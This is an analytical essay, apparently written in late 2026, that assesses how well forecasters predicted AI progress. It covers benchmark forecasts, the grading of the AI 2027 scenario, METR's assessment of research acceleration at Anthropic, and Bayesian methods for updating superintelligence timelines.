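Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were too low, and most panellists' forecasts were even lower. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred.

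Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024 and he wasn't sure the faster pace would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and the same rate of progress would later take it from 10% to 20%, not 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and has forecast more accurately since. His forecast that the leading companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

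The same pattern appeared earlier, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's resolved questions. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters underestimated the scores more than the experts did.

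LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Parity is slightly less than the question required, but it came well before all three dates.

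Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* explains why some superforecasters had expected an early win for AI and thought it would mean little. The human baseline comes from 2024, the AIs answer different questions, and many of those questions concern weather, sport or share prices, where access to data matters more than judgement. New systems are also tested every two weeks, so one could beat the baseline by luck. The Metaculus Cup provides stronger evidence because AIs and people answered the same questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs took first, second and fifth place in September 2026. That counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, though it is only one tournament.

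### A famous open problem in mathematics

In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and in November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196*.

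A median of 2054 implies a small but nonzero chance of a solution by 2026. For a lognormal distribution with that median and a log standard deviation of 1, the chance of a solution within 21 months is about 0.2%. Even with a log standard deviation of 1.5, which is extremely wide, the chance is 3%.

Some of the error may come from respondents not thinking hard about the question. As in the 2023 survey, they predicted a later date for it than for high-level machine intelligence (2042), which by definition includes it. But people who had thought about it were wrong too. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast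 "pure fantasy".

### People who already expected fast progress

The 421 people who forecast 2025 in AI Digest's open survey mostly had short timelines. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
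| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath a year ahead, whereas most LEAP members, answering months later, gave forecasts that were far too low. Their benchmark errors went in both directions. Some reasoned that scores rise rapidly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve, but SWE-bench Verified scores rose more slowly than they expected.

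The survey respondents' two worst forecasts were about revenue and public concern about technology, rather than benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that the correct starting figure and the fastest commonly used growth rate would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion, which is still much too low. Respondents overestimated public concern threefold.

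Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have caused a big change in GDP or employment by now. AI revenue did grow faster than expected, but the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July is less than 0.1% of world output, so revenue can grow several times faster than expected without noticeably changing GDP.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it contains so many numbers and dates. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each number a "pace of progress", where 1 means reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October. About two months of predicted growth took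 six months, so the pace was roughly one-third.

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Across all 15, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The AI Futures Project thought these figures gave computing power too much weight, so it averaged by category instead and settled on about 65%.

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing those times by 0.65 shows that this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

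In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to roughly 70% to 90%. At those speeds, and without the allowance for slower growth, the scenario's superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. The two grades aren't directly comparable, because the August one leaves out some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was among the scenario's worst misses. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. Scores did pass 85% later, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview.

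Other misses went in various directions:

- The authors call public attention to AI their biggest error. They had expected much more of it by now, though they suspect they chose a poor measure.
- The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. In early 2026 the authors thought the real lead was two months at most.
- The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as far as the authors could tell.
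- Revenue grew faster than in the story. Todd notes that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The strangest case is uplift in AI research, which in February was advancing at only 17% of the scenario's pace. One of its co-authors explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Lifland and colleagues later calculated that the near doubling of Anthropic's pace, which METR reported in November, put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given such a speed-up only about a 4% chance. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x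 six weeks before METR's report.

AI's contribution probably did grow a lot in those nine months, but the reversal also shows how poorly anyone can measure it. The February grade compared two guesses by the scenario's authors, and METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3x to 3x. Uplift matters more to a forecast of superintelligence than any other number in the scenario, but its grade is the least reliable.

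The pace method is also limited because it assumes that reality follows the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed. Most of the graded predictions concern the years before AI automates coding, so a good grade gives little support to the scenario's later predictions.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) checked the 90% claim, charitably reading it as being about Anthropic alone. By then Amodei was saying that it had come true at Anthropic, but Redwood concluded that it had not. *2025 in AI predictions*, a graded list, also marks the prediction false and adds that the number of lines is a poor measure.

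The programmer Taelin, who is on the same list, wrongly expected the company HOC to have an AI by the end of 2025 that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as Taelin could. Gary Marcus was very wrong about the famous problems, but he correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

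Todd finds that company leaders were the main group to predict progress too soon, and only by a little. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would take six months took six to 18. In March 2025 Anthropic expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, about 22 months ahead. If the wait is one to three times as long as predicted, as Todd's rule suggests, such systems will arrive between early 2027 and autumn 2030. Redwood Research gave the original date about a 6% chance. Todd's rule comes from much shorter predictions about more modest achievements, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's.

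Most longer-range forecasts of fast progress are still unresolved. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of the essay's eight main predictions to be on track and one, that freely available models would fade, to be clearly wrong. The other four are undecided or too early to grade.

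### Scoring a probability

Forecasts of a number are easy to compare with the result. For a probability, forecasters usually use the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The AI Digest survey had a few questions of this kind, about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its own models during 2025.

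| Risk | Median forecast of a higher rating | Did OpenAI raise it? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| AI acting autonomously | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| **Average** | | | **0.26** |

(On a further question, about persuasion, the median forecast was 40%, but OpenAI dropped the category and nobody could score it.)

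The average score is slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time would have earned, even though the median forecast was on the right side of 50% for two of the three. The 30% forecast made the average worse, but that doesn't show it was a bad forecast, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. The outcome favours a rival forecast of 60% by only two to one.

Suppose one person gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and another gives it 3%. If it arrives by then, the first person will have given that outcome ten times the probability the second did. If it doesn't, the second person will have given that outcome only about 1.4 times the probability the first did (97% against 70%), which is weak evidence for the sceptics' view. A single outcome is strong evidence only against very confident forecasts, like the 0.2% that a typical answer about mathematics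 seemed to imply.

Checking a 30% forecast properly requires many forecasts of about 30%. A forecaster is well calibrated if roughly 30% of those events happen, 60% of the events given 60%, and so on. Luck still plays a large part with as many as 20 independent events. If each has a 30% chance, between four and eight will happen about four times in five. But if the true chance were 50%, eight or fewer would still happen about one time in four. Nobody has close to 20 resolved forecasts on the arrival of a new level of AI.

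### How much the record can support

The resolved questions are far from independent. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons all rose quickly for much the same reason, and Todd traces many of his misses to his doubt about whether the faster trend would last. If every pair of *n* questions has errors with correlation ρ, together they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, an invented figure, five questions count as 1.3 and a hundred count as 1.4. The tendency to underestimate AI is better supported than that suggests, because it also appears in the 2022 tournament and in forecasts of revenue. But it still covers about four years of one technology.

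Most of the graders have some interest in the result. Todd and *AI 2027* both graded their own forecasts, though *AI 2027* published its spreadsheet and preferred an average that made its forecasts look worse. METR's evidence on Anthropic depends on the company's cooperation. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder says the company redacted data because the data could help competitors, and critics doubt METR can be a real check on a company that controls its access.

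People also tend to remember the forecasters who turned out to be right. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", which Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls in Astral Codex Ten a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the years that followed. That is impressive for a forecast written before ChatGPT, but less so when we don't know how many comparable scenarios were wrong and forgotten.

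A bigger problem is that good short-range forecasts don't seem to show who is right about the long range. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups scored about equally well. Someone can expect every benchmark score to rise quickly and still think superintelligence is decades away, if they doubt that the gains carry over to real work. Naam notes that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks has grown far more slowly than *AI 2027* implied. Benchmark questions may also be biased towards surprisingly fast gains, because researchers write benchmarks that current models fail and companies then train for them. Sarma and colleagues note that the leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

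Superforecasters' reputation rests on studies such as one from 2015, which found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead. The end of 2029 is more than 1,100 days away, so that reputation doesn't extend to questions like this either.

### Should forecasts move earlier to compensate?

If people have underestimated AI for four years, it seems natural to shift today's forecasts earlier, and there is a decent case for doing so with LEAP's panel. Assuming panellists made their time-horizon forecast when Todd joined, in August 2025, they expected AI to take 16 months to reach a three-hour time horizon, and it took eight. If their expected waits for AGI are also twice as long as they should be, halving them would raise the experts' chance of AGI by the end of 2029 from 1.5–6%, depending on the curve, to 7.5–11%. That is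 a large change for anyone planning around the panel's forecasts, but the new figures still wouldn't be close to the AI Futures Project's.

The adjustment makes less sense for people who have already made it. Todd says he fixed his mistakes a year ago, and many forecasters moved their dates after METR's November report, so shifting again for the same errors would count them twice. The panel's bias also tells us little about people who never shared it. Up to August, *AI 2027* had, if anything, predicted events too early. November's surprise went the other way, but it is one estimate of one company's progress, and the *AI 2027* team has already updated its forecasts in response.

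## How should the probability change as evidence arrives and time passes?

The chance of superintelligence by a fixed date changes even when there is no news, because every month that passes without it leaves less time before the deadline. If *F* is the forecaster's original curve and superintelligence has not arrived by time *t*, the chance that it arrives by a later date *D* is

P(*T* ≤ *D*, given *T* > *t*) = [*F*(*D*) − *F*(*t*)] / [1 − *F*(*t*)].

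The top of the fraction is the probability that lay between *t* and the deadline, and the bottom is all the probability left at *t*.

### A year with no news

A forecaster who is certain that the hazard is constant, with a median of eight years, gives a 23% chance of superintelligence within three years. If it has not arrived after one year, the chance by the original deadline falls to 16%, but the chance within the next three years is still 23%, because the year of waiting does not change the forecaster's estimate of the hazard.

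Most people are less certain. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence is either close, with a hazard of 0.5 a year, or far off, with a hazard of 0.02, and gives each possibility 50%. The chance of arrival within a year is 39% in the first case and 2% in the second, and the overall chance within three years is 42%. Then a year passes without superintelligence. That had a 61% chance of happening if the hazard is high and a 98% chance if it is low, so the probability of the high hazard falls to

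0.5 × 0.61 / (0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 38%.

The chance by the original deadline drops to 27%. The chance within the next three years drops too, to 33%, because the forecaster now has more reason to think superintelligence is far off.

Someone who sees superintelligence as a project with a known amount of work left should adjust their probability in the opposite direction, since a year of the work is now done. The last row of this table uses the narrow lognormal curve with a median of eight years.

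| Forecast | Within 3 years, at the start | Same deadline, a year later | Next 3 years, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 23% | 16% | 23% |
| High or low hazard, 50% each | 42% | 27% | 33% |
| Narrow lognormal | 2.5% | 2.5% | 8% |

People with very short timelines have to lower their odds fastest as time passes without an arrival. Someone might give a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) a 60% chance of arriving during 2027, spread evenly over the year. If it has not arrived by the start of July, they should lower that to 43%. But if a company could keep a SAR secret for four months, an outsider who has heard of none by the start of July can rule out only an arrival in January or February, and should still put the chance of a 2027 arrival at 56%.

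### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In practice, a year without superintelligence also brings a lot of news about AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes a November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years.

Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal data, and four researchers did so from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and if so, how much of the change was due to AI. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, about 15 interviews, and figures on computing power, headcount and algorithmic efficiency. It held back a few things it considered too sensitive.

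The main published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes, the internal index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly private ones. Item response theory, a statistical method, puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so a model gets a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. The analyst then fits separate straight lines to the scores over time for an earlier and a later period, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

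METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only "well-specified tasks", which a computer or a language model can mark. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models the company had not released.

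The cause is harder to establish. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. It attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI's help with research, but this figure is a guess, and other causes probably played a large role when it began in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a batch of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits with AI's help being a cause, since the scores began to climb at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Anthropic reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, under supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

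### Evidence that nobody outside can see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that its staff disagreed about how to read the data.

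A verdict given without its evidence can still be informative if the people giving it would have reached a different one from different data. There is some reason to think METR would have. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that METR takes no payment for its evaluations. However, it needs companies' permission to carry them out.

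The best-known objection to the published part comes from Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord gets an acceleration of only 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its reasoning that Anthropic left in. Shlegeris describes METR's reasoning fairly, but readers who cannot see the unpublished evidence cannot check whether it answers Ord.

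AI progress has also sped up before for a different reason. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. AI was doing very little AI research then. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when METR compares the company with its rivals instead of its own past, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced.

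METR lists ways it could have erred in either direction. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better than it is. But the index may also understate recent gains. Rodriguez points out that AI's mathematics scores are rising hardly any faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

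Several similar numbers are now in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Estimate | Speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5x | Overall progress |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x | Overall progress, without the newest internal models |
| METR, test scores | 1.9x | Overall progress, with those models |
| Ord | 1.4x | The same scores, allowing for a one-off jump |
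| METR, all evidence | About 2x | Overall progress on well-specified tasks |
| AI Futures Project | 1.7x | The part due to AI |

The AI Futures Project derived the last figure from METR's report. (As a check, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) Applying the same 80% to Ord's figure would give 1.3x, the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. So whether there was a great surprise depends heavily on whether the jump was a one-off.

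### Why twice as fast is a lot

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' productivity. Cotra works backwards to estimate how much more.

Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If each normally contributes half of progress, algorithms have to advance three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, they have to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

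Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and compute grows no faster than before, then research output rises only as the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling output therefore requires labour to become four to nine times as productive. Because the company also uses up easy ideas faster, labour productivity has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that the required increase is about tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

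That is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. But METR considers those polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. Anthropic had estimated in the spring that doubling overall progress would take an uplift ten times larger than the one it was seeing. Redwood Research calculated this to be roughly 40x and thought it was much too high. If 40x were right, either the staff's 12x would be far too low or AI would not be responsible for most of the doubling.

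Cotra's main worry is that the speed-up will compound. A company that makes two years of progress in one could use the result to make the next two years of progress in six months, and the two after that in three. She writes that extrapolating this naively leads to superintelligence within a year, and she calls it naive because each round could meet limits that the previous one did not. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in its final view.

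### The AI Futures Project's answer

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts, less than three months after their previous ones. They estimated the date of a SAR in several ways, all assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
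| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-only explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method has two dates because the forecasters ran it with and without uncertainty about its inputs. The fourth has two because it depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago. If it was helping a good deal, as Anthropic's staff reported, uplift has grown more slowly since then and the SAR arrives in December. If it was hardly helping, all the growth has happened in a single year, so the trend is steeper and the SAR arrives in July.

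All of these methods except Davidson's model and the full simulation leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates are too late if that acceleration happens. Davidson's model puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if there is a software-only explosion, which people like Ege Erdil doubt.

The table contains fewer than six independent pieces of evidence, because nearly every row depends on one year of data from one company, on METR's interpretation of those data, or on what the company's staff say about themselves. If the jump in late 2025 was a one-off, most of the dates move later together.

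After weighing these results, the group settled on a likely SAR in 2027 and a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

### Conditioning on a surprise

Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. The forecasters then used the same model to predict what would happen next.

They did this by filtering out the simulated runs that did not match the speed-up and looking at the dates in the rest. This applies Bayes' rule correctly if the model is sound and the observation is exact. The February 2027 median relies on both conditions, and neither holds very well.

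Conditioning the model on an event that occurs in 4% of its runs leaves only 400 of 10,000, and those 400 are extreme cases. In the typical remaining run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. Yet Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions alone. The real speed-up may therefore have come from something the model represents poorly, such as large numbers of agents carrying out researchers' half-formed ideas. That kind of gain could level off, whereas in the remaining runs AI with good taste replaces the researchers within months.

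When a model gives a low probability to something that happens, part of the blame should fall on the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in a model that gave the observation a 4% chance, and kept 10% for the possibility that some other model, which would have given it 20%, was the right one. The probability that the other model is right then rises from 10% to

0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.04) = 36%.

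The filtered runs contain no information about what happens in that 36%. Lifland and colleagues tried different inputs and different structures to find out why their model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried a second filter, which required a speed-up of 1.2x in May as well as 1.7x in November. This moved the dates later, because in most runs that reach 1.7x by November, the speed-up grows even faster than from 1.2x to 1.7x between those months.

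The observation is also inexact. METR's estimate could be wrong, so a forecaster should ask how likely METR was to publish such a report if the true speed-up was large, and how likely if it was not. Say that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. With a prior of 4%, the chance that the speed-up really is that large becomes

0.04 × 0.7 / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 23%.

Filtering the runs treats this 23% as if it were 100%. The result depends heavily on the chance of a false alarm, set here at 0.1. A chance of 0.02 gives 59%, and a chance of 0.3 gives 9%. Outsiders have little basis for choosing among these values because Anthropic removed the evidence that would settle the question.

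Allowing for measurement error can change the forecast a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a SAR has an 85% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the large speed-up is real and a 15% chance if it isn't. Before the report, the forecaster put the overall chance at 18%. Filtering raises it to 85%, but allowing for measurement error raises it only to 31%.

The AI Futures Project could have reasoned soundly and still ended up well above 31%. It already regarded the model that produced the 4% as incomplete, and it had evidence besides METR's report. In this example, a forecaster who began at 13% instead of 4%, to allow for what the model leaves out, would reach 51% on the same report and give a SAR even odds by the end of 2027. The choice of prior matters about as much here as the quality of METR's evidence, but it gets far less discussion.

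### Twenty months of revisions

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions since *AI 2027* came out.

| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028 | It was 2027 when he began writing |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder (AC) is late 2029 | A new model, with less help from AI before the AC |
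| April 2026 | His median for the AC is mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again; even odds of a SAR before 2029 | Estimates from uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | A SAR is likely in 2027 | METR's report |

The rows concern different milestones, so the gaps between them show only roughly how far anyone's forecast moved. Newspapers have added to the confusion. After the December revision, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had moved its superintelligence forecast to 2034, but quoted Kokotajlo giving his own as "around 2030". According to Astral Codex Ten, the other authors' medians at the time of the first forecast ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, so the group never shared a single date.

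The April 2026 revision relied heavily on judgement as well as new data. AI Futures Project gave four reasons for it. METR had published a revised set of tasks, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

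If time horizons grew at a steady exponential rate from one hour, those last two changes would bring the AC forward by about 25 months. The lower threshold would account for six to nine of those months, depending on which change is applied first. The actual move was smaller because the model also includes AI speeding up research. So around a third of the revision could reflect one person's impression of one model. Part of the rest came from METR's new tasks, which made the trend steeper even though the AIs had not changed.

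By August, Lifland and colleagues had better methods and felt "somewhat more confident" in their forecasts. The largest revision came 12 weeks later.

### Are the swings a bad sign?

Good forecasters change their minds, but they shouldn't be able to predict which way. If someone gives superintelligence by the end of 2029 a 30% chance today and expects to say 40% next year, they already have reasons for the higher figure and should move now. In symbols,

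P(today) = average of P(later),

where the average runs over everything the forecaster might learn in between, weighted by how likely it is.

This does not mean that upward and downward revisions should be equally common. With a constant hazard and a median of eight years, there is an 8% chance that superintelligence arrives within the next year, in which case the probability goes to 100%. Otherwise it falls from 23% to 16%. The average is

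0.083 × 100% + 0.917 × 15.9% = 22.9%,

exactly where it began, even though the forecaster expects to revise downwards 11 times out of 12.

The rule applies to the probability of a given event by a given deadline, not to median dates. The same forecaster's median moves a year later with every year that passes, without any error on their part. Some people who mock forecasters whose dates "keep slipping" overlook this.

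A long run of large revisions in one direction is more suspicious. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the best-known forecast of the early 2020s, in which Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when companies could afford it. Her original forecast centred on the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040, and she has since moved it closer. Most of her assumptions held up well, but she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. A forecaster who corrects an error like this a little at a time will make a steady series of revisions. Someone who learns that the rate is 200% should make the whole correction at once.

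The field as a whole seems to update too little. Todd found that nearly every group had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Good forecasters can all be surprised once, but surprises in the same direction year after year suggest that people correct for only part of their error.

The AI Futures Project does better on this test, since its dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Its problem, if it has one, would be moving too far each time. This can be measured. For a forecaster who updates properly, the squares of all the changes in a probability, from the first forecast until the event is settled, add up on average to

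*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the first forecast. A forecast that starts at 50% should therefore have squared changes totalling about 0.25 over its lifetime.

A forecaster might put the chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2028 at 50%, then 25%, then 50% again and then 80%. These numbers are invented, but they roughly follow the shape of Kokotajlo's revisions. The squares of the three changes add up to about 0.21 (0.06 + 0.06 + 0.09). The last step, from 80% to either 0% or 100%, will add 0.16 on average if the 80% is right. The expected total is then about 0.37, or 1.5 times the 0.25 that a sound forecaster starting at 50% would average. This may be a sign of overreaction, but one series of four forecasts can easily exceed the average by chance, and nobody has enough such series about AI to say more.

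### Should they have known already?

Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that forecasters updated too late. He argues that the evidence was already available and that anyone who made a major update in November had made a mistake earlier.

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. In July, Kwa (2026) examined Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' productivity, though others at METR disagreed. In late September, Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had sped up by at least 1.5x.

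Under Cotra's assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity makes algorithms advance about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. That is within the range Greenblatt already expected for the year. Kwa's result was a lower limit, so it was consistent with a bigger speed-up but gave little reason to expect one.

The 1.5x figure from September was stronger evidence, and forecasters who ignored it until METR's report were six weeks late. But it did not separate AI's contribution from everything else, and that separation was the main thing METR's report added. The AI Futures Project published nothing between mid-August and 10 November, so its apparent jump on 10 November also reflects whatever it learned in between.

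Outsiders also lacked information that Anthropic had. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the same report, the company's central estimate was just under two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was accurate, but it left readers thinking progress was slower than the company's own analysts believed.

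Mowshowitz is therefore partly right about the delay, but he goes too far in treating a large update as proof of an earlier mistake. Events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 4% chance still happen one time in 25. A better test is whether forecasters said beforehand what would change their minds. Greenblatt wrote in the spring that a true fourfold uplift would cut his median for the AC from four years to 1.3. After METR's report, he moved in the way he had said he would. He said that he had been seriously wrong about the pace of the year, and called it a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

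### When people slow things down on purpose

News of a deliberate delay should also change the forecast, and its effect is easier to calculate. If *F*(*D*) is the probability of reaching a milestone by date *D*, postponing the milestone by a time δ lowers that probability to *F*(*D* − δ). For a short delay, the drop is about δ times the slope of *F* at *D*.

Suppose a forecaster gives top-expert-dominating AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and that around that date, moving the deadline a month later adds five percentage points. The five-point figure is invented, and the delays are Lifland's December estimates.

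| Measure | Delay | Chance before 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| Anthropic postpones one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | 49.5% |
| Companies wait 14 days before using each new model for research | About 4 weeks | 45% |
| Companies wait 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months | 25% to 33% |

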